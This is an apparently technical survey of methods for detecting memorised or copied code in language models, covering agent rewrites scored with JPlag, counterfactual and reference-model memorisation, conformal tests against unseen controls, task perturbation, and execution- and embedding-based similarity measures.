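In the first part of the study, five agents each rewrote Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping program, under three prompts. All 15 versions eventually passed the tests, and the rewriting took a median of 18 minutes, not counting repairs. The median JPlag similarity was 64% when the prompt asked for new names in the same file layout, 51% when it also asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a completely new architecture. However, one agent had its highest similarity, 75%, under the last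 prompt because it had left old files beside the new ones.

For the second part, each of three agents rewrote the six projects three times with the new-architecture prompt, producing 54 versions. Moumoula and colleagues used 25% as their main threshold but noted that no accepted value exists for whole projects.

| Project | What it does | Median similarity | Range | Below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
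| Deep-Live-Cam | Swaps faces in video | 9.1% | 1.8–29.4% | 7 of 9 |
| algo | Sets up a private network | 6.8% | 2.2–48.2% | 7 of 9 |
| agenticSeek | Runs an AI agent locally | 14.0% | 5.7–28.3% | 8 of 9 |
| ChatTTS | Generates speech | 16.5% | 9.1–36.7% | 7 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate | Translates scientific papers | 11.1% | 4.8–19.0% | 9 of 9 |
| heretic | Removes refusals from language models | 26.0% | 5.5–80.4% | 4 of 9 |

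In total, 42 of the 54 versions scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the tests. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so some of the 34 may fail in ways the tests missed. This matters less for the similarity scores, which do not depend on every function working.

The scores varied widely even when nothing in the set-up changed. Three runs of the same Claude model on algo gave 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Moumoula and colleagues attributed 61% of the total variation in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same agent on the same project, 14% to differences between projects, and only 0.1% to the choice of agent. The remaining 25% came from particular agents doing better or worse on particular projects. These shares are rough because each combination had only three runs, but repetition was still the largest source of variation when the researchers left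 out heretic, where an agent had failed to delete old files.

For 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, identical runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold. Anyone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring version. In this study, three attempts were always enough to get below the threshold, since every combination produced at least one version at 17.2% or lower. Readers can't tell from a single published score how many attempts were made.

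The study of rewrites also provides a newer base rate for unrelated code. Across 1,215 pairs of versions from different projects, the median similarity was 3.0% and the highest was 10.5%. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored no higher than 10.5% against their own original. If every independent program scored in that range, a score of 10.5% or less would multiply the odds that an agent had rewritten the original by 22/54, or about 0.4, so even odds would become 2 to 5. That is some evidence of independence, but much weaker than a reader might expect from a score near zero. Chardet 7's maximum of 1.29% was below the lowest of the 54 scores, 1.8%, so the study doesn't show that a rewrite made with the original at hand would often score as low as chardet 7 did.

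### Comparing rewrites with independent versions

Because the text could change so much, Moumoula and colleagues looked for traces of the original that might survive a rewrite. They used the list of outside libraries that a program imports and a "fingerprint" of 97 to 172 facts per project, including distinctive pieces of text, numbers, function names and configuration values. For each rewrite, they calculated the share of the original's facts that it kept.

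This seemed to work at first. The rewrites kept an average of 53.6% of the original's imports and 47.7% of its fingerprint, while unrelated projects contained only 9.8% of the imports and 12.7% of the fingerprint. Even among the rewrites with less than 25% JPlag similarity, 93% contained more of the fingerprint than any unrelated project did.

The researchers then compared the rewrites with matched controls. For each project, one of them wrote an independent version from a description of what the program had to do. The control had to pass the same behavioural tests and have a JPlag similarity of 0%. On average, the controls contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites. The controls contained 49.7% of a related set of individual facts, compared with 44.5% for the rewrites.

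Here, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite retains more of the original than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. A perfect test would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.45 for imports (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65) and 0.40 for the individual facts (95% interval 0.15 to 0.67). Neither signal separated the groups better than chance, but with only six controls the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderately useful signal.

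This is because the task imposes many of these facts. A face-swapping program uses the image library OpenCV and the face-analysis library InsightFace no matter who writes it. The researchers had chosen facts that were rare among six projects from different fields, which favours facts specific to one field. A judge would filter many of them out as demands of the industry. A filter that removes n-grams common in general Python code would keep them, because they are rare outside face-swapping. A filter can identify them as standard only if it compares the code with other programs for the same task.

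Results differed widely between projects. The rewrites of algo contained 49.3% of the individual facts and its control only 17.8%, so the rewrites seem to have kept something of the original that the task alone doesn't explain. Part of the gap arose because the control left out the code for setting up remote servers, but the rewrites were still 25.8 percentage points ahead on the one module that both versions covered. On agenticSeek the control was ahead by 28.7 points. The agents were told to depart from the original's design, whereas the control followed the usual conventions of the field, which may explain why it looked more like the original than the rewrites did.

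The controls are the weakest part of the study, as Moumoula and colleagues acknowledge. One person wrote all six after reading the originals, which could have made the controls more like them. The requirement of 0% similarity may have made them less alike, by steering the author away from natural choices. Because of that requirement, the controls also can't show how often JPlag would flag an independent program. The same person expanded the controls after seeing the first results, and for Deep-Live-Cam this reversed the finding, with the rewrites going from 8.3 points ahead of the first control to 2.5 points behind the expanded one. Several controls for each project, written by programmers who had never seen the original, would give a much firmer answer.

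Six projects is also a small sample, and five of them mostly connect existing machine-learning libraries. A program whose value lies in its own algorithms, as chardet's does, might leave more recognisable traces in a rewrite. The agents used only a few models, some of them built to be cheap, and stronger models might rewrite more thoroughly or consistently.

The study's most important limit as evidence about memorisation is that every agent had the original in its workspace, so it tests copying from text that a model can read while it writes. A model working only from its training may reproduce the design without the wording, as Claude seems to have done with chardet, or may reproduce a few passages exactly. Some of the models may also have been trained on these public projects, and the researchers could not separate what an agent took from its workspace from what it took from training. They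 did not run any agent from a description alone, so it is unknown how an agent would score without access to the original.

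## Experiments that vary what a model has seen or been asked

A similarity score compares two texts, but to say that a model memorised code is to claim that it wrote the code because it had trained on it. Researchers can test that claim by changing a possible cause and checking whether the output changes. They can leave the code out of the training data, compare it with similar code that the model has never seen, or alter the task.

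### Training with and without an example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea of leaving an example out into a measurement. They adapted a definition that Feldman had proposed in 2020 for models that assign labels. Let *D* be the training data, *x* one example in it and *S* a random subset of *D*. *A*(*S*) is the model that results from training on *S*, and *M* measures how well a model predicts *x*. The counterfactual memorisation of *x* is the difference between two averages:

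mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*), where *S* contains *x*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*), where *S* does not contain *x*]

E is the average over many subsets and training runs. To compute *M*, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the true text before each token and counted how often its most probable next token was right. A model can therefore score well on a passage it could not write out in full without help.

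Suppose that models trained with `load_prices` predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 72%. The function's score is the difference, 0.18. The models trained without it still get the grammar, the loop and `csv.DictReader` right, and fail mainly on the part number and the remark about Doreen. The subtraction therefore removes what a model can predict from general skill. Walker left that filtering to expert witnesses, but here nobody has to list the standard elements first.

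In a collection of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found that unusual text scored highest. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, while a report on stock options that followed a common template scored 0.04. Very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them predicted them badly.

The exact version of this experiment requires a new training run for every example. Zhang and colleagues needed far fewer runs because they trained 400 models for each collection, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 of the models had trained on any given document and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to test every document. But these models had only about 112 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and OLMo 2 32B has nearly 300 times as many. *TRAP* (2026) describes a version with just two models,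 each trained on one half of the data, so that exactly one of them has trained on any given example. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, since it depends on a single split and a single run of each model.

For code, copies are a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose 15 files contain the same function and each model trains on a random quarter of all files. A model that wasn't trained on one copy still has a 98% chance of having been trained on another. Every copy would score close to zero, even if all the models could recite the function. Zhang and colleagues wanted this effect because they were looking for rare text. In an audit of a code model, it would hide clear cases such as the 41 recitations in GitHub's study of Copilot, all of which appeared in at least ten public files. A researcher would have to remove all the copies from the training data together to find those cases.

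### One reference model for many functions

Pappu and colleagues applied the counterfactual definition to code completion. Retraining a model for each example would have taken too much compute, so they used a single control model that was not trained on any of the test examples. This also deals with copies within the test set, because the control model was not trained on those either.

Researchers had Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python examples, mostly for cryptographic tasks, so they could choose which models trained on them. An example counted as memorised if the tested model's completion was within a normalised edit distance of 0.1 from the original and the control model's was not. Gemini Nano-1 memorised 17.6% of the examples in the main set when fine-tuned directly on them, but 0.9% when the original completions affected it only through a reward model, which scores completions during training.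 The researchers also planted invented file paths containing people's names. The directly fine-tuned model reproduced these in 50% of cases, and the other model never did.

The planted paths show how much the choice of control matters. Each path appeared in about 15 examples, so removing one example would have left the model with many others to learn from. The fixed control model had seen none of the paths, and comparison with it detected them.

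The cut-off of 0.1 can exaggerate small differences. If the tested model's completion is at a distance of 0.10 and the control model's is at 0.11, the example counts as memorised although the two models did almost equally well. Pappu and colleagues chose the value by looking at examples, but they also plotted both distances, so readers can see how many cases are close to the cut-off.

An earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before it trained on the code in question) can also serve as a reference model. In one set of experiments, Pappu and colleagues trained Gemma models directly on people's preferences between completions and used the original models as controls. They found that the smaller trained model had memorised 18.2% of the main set and the larger one 19.5%.

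Meeus and colleagues tested real training code by comparing the final OLMo-3-32B model with a checkpoint from before it trained on a dataset of Python functions. The final model reproduced 1.6% of the functions nearly word for word, but the earlier checkpoint already reproduced 1.2%. Someone auditing only the final model would have attributed all 1.6% to training on that dataset. The 1.2% may still reflect memorisation rather than generalisation, because the dataset consists of rewritten public code and the earlier checkpoint may have trained on close relatives of it. Meeus and colleagues could not distinguish such memorisation from the prediction of boilerplate that any good model would produce.

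An earlier checkpoint has also had less training overall. The final model may complete a function better because it has improved at programming in general, and the comparison would count that improvement as memorisation. A fairer reference model would have had the same amount of further training on different code.

### Comparing with text the model has not seen

Cooper and colleagues vary the text they give to a fixed model. They collect matched controls, which resemble the tested passages in source, format and length but were not in the training data. They give the model the start of each passage and calculate the probability it assigns to the true continuation. If that probability is higher for a tested passage than for almost all the controls, the passage's predictability is a poor explanation for the result.

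With *N* controls, the result for a passage *s* is a conformal p-value:

p(*s*) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose a researcher compares `load_prices` with 99 unseen functions and one of them scores at least as high. The p-value is (1 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.02, so `load_prices` counts as memorised at a chosen false-positive rate of 5%, but not at 1%.

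If the model had not trained on `load_prices`, and the function were otherwise like the controls, the function would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would reach the top five 5% of the time. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

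The chosen rate is an average over all the control sets a researcher might have drawn. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate will be slightly above the target for 44% of possible sets, but no higher than 0.18% for 95% of them. The rate also applies to each passage separately, so an audit of 10,000 functions at 0.1% would produce about ten false flags if the model had memorised none of them.

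### Probabilities and the Wikipedia results

Many extraction tests use greedy decoding, which gives only a yes or a no for each passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that this is unreliable, because in ordinary use models often draw their tokens at random. They calculate the chance that the passage appears at least once in *n* attempts. If its probability on each attempt is *p*, that chance is

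1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A continuation with a probability of 1% may never appear under greedy decoding, but 100 random samples have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Calculating this chance takes no extra computing time, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Cooper and colleagues combined these probabilities with matched controls. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. The table shows the results alongside those from greedy decoding.

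| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly, greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model completed ten tokens correctly far more often than 50, but the longer continuations revealed more memorisation. The model can be almost certain of the next ten tokens of an unseen passage, so a training passage needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. At 50 tokens, a probability of about nine in a million is enough, because unseen continuations of that length are so improbable. Comparing single tokens is nearly useless, because the model predicted the token correctly for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls.

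The results are sensitive to controls that turn out to have been in the training data. Such controls make the test miss memorised passages, but they don't make it flag more passages that weren't memorised. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where a passage has to beat every control.

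To test whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared each one with a later book by the same author. For example, *The Secret of Secrets* (2025) was the control for *The Da Vinci Code*. They removed quotations of older works from the controls, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in the control for *The Hunger Games*, and used the highest remaining score in each control as the threshold. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* but almost nothing of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. This version of the test has no false-positive rate, because it uses only one control for each book and the passages overlap. A second unseen book by the same author might have set a higher threshold.

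The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of appearing. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if it is more probable than the controls and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts.

A passage that does not score higher than the controls may still be memorised. Another prompt might lead the model to reproduce it, or the model might store it in a form that does not raise the probability of the exact wording. The test limits false positives but does not estimate how many memorised passages it misses.

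### Finding controls for code

Cooper and colleagues ran no experiments on code. Matched controls for code would have to be in the same programming language as the tested functions, do similar jobs, have similar lengths, and use prompts that reveal about as much of the function. A control set of mostly short utility functions would be a poor match for numerical algorithms, because the utilities are easier for a model to predict.

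Code written after the training data ended is the obvious source of controls, but much of it is copied from older projects. A researcher would therefore have to search the training data for near-copies of every control, which is possible only when the data is public, as it is for OLMo 2. For most commercial models, outsiders know little more than the training cutoff date.

Genuinely new code can cause the opposite error. It may use library functions that did not exist during training, which the model will predict badly. The controls then score too low, the threshold drops, and the test flags too many functions that the model has not memorised. Recent public code also includes the output of code models, which another model may predict unusually well. Developers could avoid most of these problems by choosing files at random before training and holding back every copy of them, but outsiders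 can't do this for a finished model.

Even with good controls, a test's average false-positive rate can be misleading. Suppose 2% of the functions in both groups are trivial, simply returning a stored value, and the model completes all of these with near certainty. At a false-positive rate of 2%, almost all the false flags would fall on trivial functions. The overall rate would still be correct, but a flag on a trivial function would not be evidence of memorisation. Using separate controls for each kind of code would solve this, but would require many more controls.

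### Whether extraction is reliable evidence

Morris and colleagues argue that generating a passage does not prove memorisation, because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a slightly relaxed version of an earlier method, which treated a text as memorised if a computer search could find a shorter prompt that produces it. Using Llama 2 13B, they found such a prompt for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, though that prompt contained several words from the remark.

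The two groups draw different conclusions. Cooper and colleagues keep extraction as evidence but require a comparison with unseen text. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits instead, by how much better the tested model predicts an example than a reference model does. In practice their estimate is

log₂(probability under the tested model / probability under the reference model)

or zero if the reference model gives the example a higher probability. If the reference model gives the line about part `KX-31499` a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻¹⁰, the tested model has memorised 30 bits. A closing bracket with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 would add only about 0.01 bits.

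Unlike the others described here, their reference model for real text was a larger model whose training data included everything the tested model had trained on. It may therefore have memorised the same examples, which would make the estimate too low.

Cooper and colleagues raise their objection about near-duplicates against both Morris and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, whose models completed many sequences deleted from their training data. The disagreement is partly about what the model is supposed to have memorised. The deletion experiment is good evidence that one particular file often did not cause the output, because other sources were enough. It does not show that the wording came from outside the training data, because the model could have learned it from a near-duplicate. A programmer worried about a licence usually needs to know whether the wording came from the training data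 at all, since a copied function may keep its licence terms in every copy.

Neither side's evidence supports relying on raw match counts. Cooper and colleagues are right that a high extraction rate is meaningful when compared with a proper baseline, and Liu and colleagues' results are a good reason to require one.

Morris and colleagues also give a reason to expect that most training code will go unflagged. They estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token. Such a model can memorise some passages in full, but only a tiny part of its training data. They predict that for most modern models, nobody can reliably tell whether an average example was in the training data.

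### Changing the task

Researchers without access to a model's probabilities or training data can still test for memorisation by changing the task. Suppose a benchmark task asks for a function, `load_prices`, that returns prices with tax, and an altered version asks for prices without tax. If the model still multiplies by `1.0725`, it has answered the original task instead of the altered one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize or Generalize?*, altered 226 Python tasks from the benchmark MBPP-Plus in three ways. They scrambled words and capital letters, they paraphrased the text, and they had GPT-4o change the logic of the solution and then adjust the task to fit, with as few changes to its wording as possible. Only the rewritten tasks have a new correct answer. Their memorisation score has two parts:

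score = average drop in accuracy on the altered tasks + max(0, similarity to the old solution − similarity to the new solution)

The similarities measure how closely the structure of the model's code for the rewritten tasks matches that of each of the two solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before and after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on the original tasks and their solutions.

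| | Before fine-tuning | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original tasks | 61.5% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy on scrambled tasks | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy on paraphrased tasks | 62.8% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy on rewritten tasks | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Similarity to old solutions | 0.157 | 0.499 |
| Similarity to new solutions | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| Memorisation score | 0.100 | 0.428 |

The second column is a useful check because the model had certainly trained on the answers. Its answers to the rewritten tasks became much more like the old solutions but no more accurate, as expected if it had memorised them.

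The score of 0.100 before fine-tuning is much weaker evidence. It comes entirely from the drop in accuracy, since the model's answers were closer to the new solutions than to the old ones. Scrambled text is harder to read, and the rewritten tasks may be harder to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trained on material that overlapped with the benchmark, but their results don't rule out that accuracy fell because the tasks were harder. Testing programmers on both versions could have shown how much harder the altered tasks were.

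Testing with paraphrases can produce the opposite error. After 20 rounds of training on the answers, the model's score fell by less than one percentage point when the tasks were reworded, so a test that used only paraphrases would have detected almost no memorisation, even though the model had memorised a lot.

The low scores for Defects4J and CVEFixes come from a study of memorisation advantage, the gap in performance between inputs that a model has probably seen and ones it probably has not. StarCoder's sensitivity to small changes in the input reached 0.8 on some of the 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity on CVEFixes stayed below 0.1 for every model, and on Defects4J it was lower than on the other program repair benchmarks. Models may not have memorised the answers to these two, or they may have memorised them well enough to recognise a slightly altered question. Scores also varied a great deal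 with the type of task, from low for summarising code to much higher for writing tests, so comparing benchmarks of different types gives little evidence of which ones leaked.

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026, it withheld most of the task and checked whether models could supply the missing parts. GPT-5.2 named the right class and method. A model cannot easily pass this kind of test through general skill, as long as the prompt does not give the answer away. Similar prompts about problems that developers fixed after the model's training would show how often it can guess correctly without having seen the fix.

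Another approach is to give the same task to many models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had coding agents build 186 complete programs from specifications, each based on a public repository. It then measured what share of the 12-token runs in each agent's code also occurred in the original. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, and 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task. All the models worked from the same specifications, so the specifications alone do not force that much overlap, and memorisation is the most likely explanation for the highest figures. However, the eight models may have trained on the same repositories and remembered less, so they are not clean controls. A large overlap also did not guarantee a working program, so a model can memorise much of a project's code and still fail the task.

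## Measures of similarity beyond text

Most of these experiments still compare the wording of the output with that of the original, using edit distance or shared runs of tokens, so they can miss cases where a model reproduces a function's logic in different code. Other measures compare two functions' structure, their embedding vectors, or the results they give when run. Each measure leaves out different details, sometimes including those that would identify a source.

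### Syntax trees and data flow

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program are nested. In the tree for `load_prices`, the `for` loop is a branch, the `if` statement is a smaller branch off it, and the names and values are the leaves. Spacing does not affect the tree.

Song, Lothritz and Tang (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, developed a tree measure called TSED. It counts the nodes that have to be inserted, deleted or renamed to turn one tree into the other. If every edit costs the same, the score is

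TSED = max(0, 1 − number of edits / number of nodes in the larger tree)

Two trees of 60 and 50 nodes that are 15 edits apart would score 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. Reordering statements or splitting a function in two takes many edits, so the score can fall sharply even if the program does the same thing.

CodeBLEU adds structure to the BLEU score. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, defined it as a weighted average of four parts:

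- The ordinary BLEU score.
- A count of shared single tokens in which keywords such as `for` and `return` have five times the weight of other tokens.
- The share of the original's subtrees that also occur in the new code, ignoring the leaves.
- The share of the original's data flow that also occurs in the new code. Data flow records which variables each variable gets its value from, and the names do not matter.

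*CodeBLEU* gives an example in which the four parts score 75%, 75%, 62% (13 of 21 subtrees) and 67% (2 of 3 data-flow items), so with equal weights the overall score is about 70%. Another example shows why the measure includes data flow. Changing `return y` to `return x` in a function that calculates a mean leaves BLEU at 95% and the subtree match at 100%, but the function now returns a different variable. *CodeBLEU* uses equal weights in its examples, while *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives a version in which subtrees and data flow make up 80% of the score.

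Ren and colleagues designed their measure to grade generated code, and it is less suitable for tracing where code came from. The subtree match ignores leaves and the data-flow match covers only variables, so both miss the multiplier `1.0725` and the part number `KX-31499`. The weighted count gives more weight to keywords, which every programmer has to use and which Walker's filter would remove.

### Vectors, judges and test runs

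The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Developers train an embedding model to give related pieces of code vectors that are closer together and unrelated pieces vectors that are further apart. If the related pieces are mostly solutions to the same task, the vectors will mainly reflect the task.

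A language model can also act as a judge, reading both functions and scoring how far they contain the same logic, for example from 0 to 1. A judge can take any detail into account, but its score depends on the wording of the instructions. In an example from Meeus and colleagues, three prompts to the same model produced scores of 0.21, 0.90 and 0.90 for one C function.

The most direct way to compare behaviour is to run both functions on the same inputs and calculate the share of results that agree. This measure ignores how the code is written, so a version of `load_prices` that used a data-analysis library could score 100%. A version that kept every line except the one about part `KX-31499` would score 0%, because that line adds an entry to every result. Two programmers working from the same detailed specification could also write functions that score 100%, so identical behaviour alone doesn't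 prove memorisation.

### Functional memorisation in four models

Meeus and colleagues first looked for memorised logic in one model, OLMo-3-32B. Their revised study of June 2026 covers four models and five programming languages. They count a training function as functionally memorised if it meets three conditions:

1. The tested model's version gives the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
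2. Its BLEU score against the original is below 0.75, so a text audit would miss it.
3. A reference model's version agrees with the original on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

The third condition applies the idea of counterfactual memorisation to behaviour. The reference models were mostly earlier checkpoints, and some of the reference models had already been trained on part of the code. StarCoder's had been trained on the same Python collection, and one of the two OLMo datasets had also appeared in earlier training. In these cases the test measures only what further training added.

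To find functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, the researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to screen functions of 10 to 50 lines, each supplied with part of its source file. They used it to check whether the function revealed how a real product or service worked and whether its owner would reasonably expect this to stay confidential. Its instructions excluded textbook algorithms, tutorials and programming exercises. Between 7% and 10% of functions passed, and the researchers kept 5,000 for most datasets.

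This filter made mistakes. One published example, a Java function that checks whether a cinema clerk can give everyone change, is an exercise from the website Codewars. A Rust function that searches for password letters solves a puzzle from Advent of Code 2016. The percentages therefore cover both business rules and well-known exercises.

Each model received the function's first line and up to 250 tokens of context, but no description of what the function should do. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, then tested the models' code. Most real functions can't run alone because they need other files, databases or online services. The agent built stand-ins for these, devised ten sets of inputs, and compared returned values, errors, printed text, changed objects and calls to other services. A test counted only if the original function ran on at least eight of the ten sets, produced at least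 two different results, and had at least 80% of its lines executed.

The agent reached a conclusive result for about 90% of functions in most datasets and 80% in Rust. The best method without an agent did so for only 12.8% of functions in one of the Python datasets. Scores from different agents had correlations between 0.74 and 0.79.

The share of filtered functions that were functionally memorised was 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3-32B, 0.7% to 2.8% for OLMo-3-7B, and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B. Near-verbatim memorisation, measured with a reference model in the same way, affected 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions.

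Some of these cases are probably noise, judging by the published totals. After the extra training, OLMo-3-32B matched the behaviour of about 8.1% of the C functions, up from 6.3% at its earlier checkpoint. The net rise is 1.8 percentage points, but 3.4% of the functions count as functionally memorised, so at least 1.6% must have matched before the extra training but not after it. Further training on a function should not normally make a model worse at reproducing it. Many of these losses probably reflect small differences in a single greedy completion, and some of the 3.4% may have the same cause. Sampling several completions from each model would help to show how many.

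Meeus and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Functional equivalence is a matter of degree, and no threshold is the only correct one.
- A small bug or a difference in output format can hide leaked logic.
- Agents and judges do not give the same answer every time.
- The final model trained on more than the tested functions, so some apparent leakage may be better programming.

The study also links functional memorisation to repetition. Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, but only 0.9 in wording. Functions it did not reproduce had an average of 14 near-duplicates in meaning. The study defined near-duplicates in meaning as having a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, so the 83 may include independent solutions to the same exercise. A model that learned a rule from dozens of separate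 solutions did not depend on any particular one, so some of these cases are hard to tell from generalisation.

### Similar wording, different behaviour

Text matching and execution mostly flagged different functions. For OLMo-3-32B, BLEU missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that BLEU flagged did not behave like the original.

Meeus and colleagues attribute the second figure to boilerplate, descriptions inside the functions, and partial matches. Two functions can begin with the same description, load their settings and report errors in the same way, and then perform different calculations. If the shared parts make up most of the text, BLEU can exceed 0.75 even though the calculations differ. Removing those parts first should lower the score, so filtering is worth trying in a text audit.

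The 66.9% includes near-copies with small changes, so it is not a false-positive rate. In one of the study's examples, OLMo-3-32B reproduced a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.88. It replaced the author's access key with a variable, and the function then failed to match the original on any input, though a programmer would still recognise the source. In another example, a simulation of spreading dust, one changed assignment reduced the agreement to 70%, just below the threshold. The study does not report how many of the 66.9% were near-copies like these and how many were boilerplate matches.

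Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, show that a small change to code's text can alter its behaviour. Their example is a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome, which reads the same backwards. Replacing one `!=` with `==` makes the function reject every palindrome except an empty string, but the two versions have a surface similarity of 0.99. A correct one-line version has a surface similarity of only 0.48.

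Dristi and Dwyer measured how similarly pairs of programs behaved by running each pair on up to 2,000 generated inputs. CodeBLEU scores averaged 0.97 for pairs in which a small edit had changed the result on every input, but only 0.49 for pairs that behaved identically after one version had been made faster. This is a serious fault in a measure of correctness, but a high score for an edited copy is right when tracing origin, because the code was still copied even if the edit introduced a bug.

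### Cheaper measures compared with execution

Execution took the agent about two minutes per function in Python and more than four in Rust, so Meeus and colleagues checked whether faster measures could predict the execution score. They used 4,510 Python functions and found that no measure had a correlation above 0.53 with that score, partly because 82% of the functions did not match on any input. OLMo-3-32B had reproduced 89 of the functions with equivalent behaviour.

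The table shows how well each group of measures found the 89. The AUC is for telling equivalent functions from non-equivalent ones.

| Measures | AUC | Found at a 1% false-positive rate | Found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.81–0.83 | 26–29% | 15–20% |
| CodeBLEU and TSED | 0.81–0.83 | 27–34% | 3–15% |
| Embeddings | 0.81–0.82 | 27–30% | 4–11% |
| Language-model judges | 0.83–0.94 | 37–68% | 16–49% |

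Embeddings did no better than text measures at a 1% false-positive rate, and they may have done worse at 0.1%. With only 89 equivalent functions, small differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for BLEU's 29% is 20% to 40%. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an interval of 58% to 78%, so it clearly did better than the text measures.

Even this judge, at a false-positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag about 44 of the 4,421 non-equivalent functions, alongside about 61 correct flags. The 68% is also the best result from a single dataset. Llama 3.3 70B with its best prompt found 60% on that dataset, but between 26% and 41% on the five others, where the researchers did not test Sonnet.

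A correct flag here means only that two functions behave alike, not that the model memorised one of them, because the 89 include functions that the reference model could also reproduce. The table is therefore good evidence about which measures can replace execution, but not about which would best test for memorisation.

### Same task or same source

Individual examples show why a high cosine similarity is hard to interpret. The table compares the original function with the versions from OLMo-3-32B and its earlier checkpoint, using vectors from the embedding model Qwen3-8B.

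| Function | Version | BLEU | Cosine | Inputs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a request to Baidu's translation service | Final model | 0.77 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | Earlier checkpoint | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Searches for password letters | Final model | 0.23 | 0.97 | 100% |
| | Earlier checkpoint | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Identifies the brand of a credit card | Final model | 0.01 | 0.87 | 90% |
| | Earlier checkpoint | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0% |

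In each pair, the final model's version scores slightly higher. But the earlier checkpoint's translation request, which matched on no inputs, scores 0.98, well above the 0.87 for the final model's credit-card function, so no single threshold can separate the two groups. The earlier checkpoint wrote a plausible translation function with the right purpose, but it used the wrong range for a random number and a different form of address. These differences hardly affected the vector.

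Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, found the same problem on a larger scale when they tested 14 embedding models on programs from coding contests. In one test, they checked whether any of the ten programs closest to a given program in other languages solved the same contest task. In the other, they checked whether any of the ten closest programs in the same language came from the same author.

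| Embedding model | Found the same problem | Found the same author |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| Doubao-Large | 86.5% | 60.1% |
| TE3-Large | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 14.2% | 97.3% |

Across all 14 models, the two results had a correlation of −0.93. With 50 authors in each language, ten random programs would include one by the right author roughly 18% of the time, so Qwen3-8B's 32.3% is weak. Meeus and colleagues used Qwen3 models for three of their four embedding measures, so their figures come mostly from models that are good at recognising tasks and poor at recognising authors.

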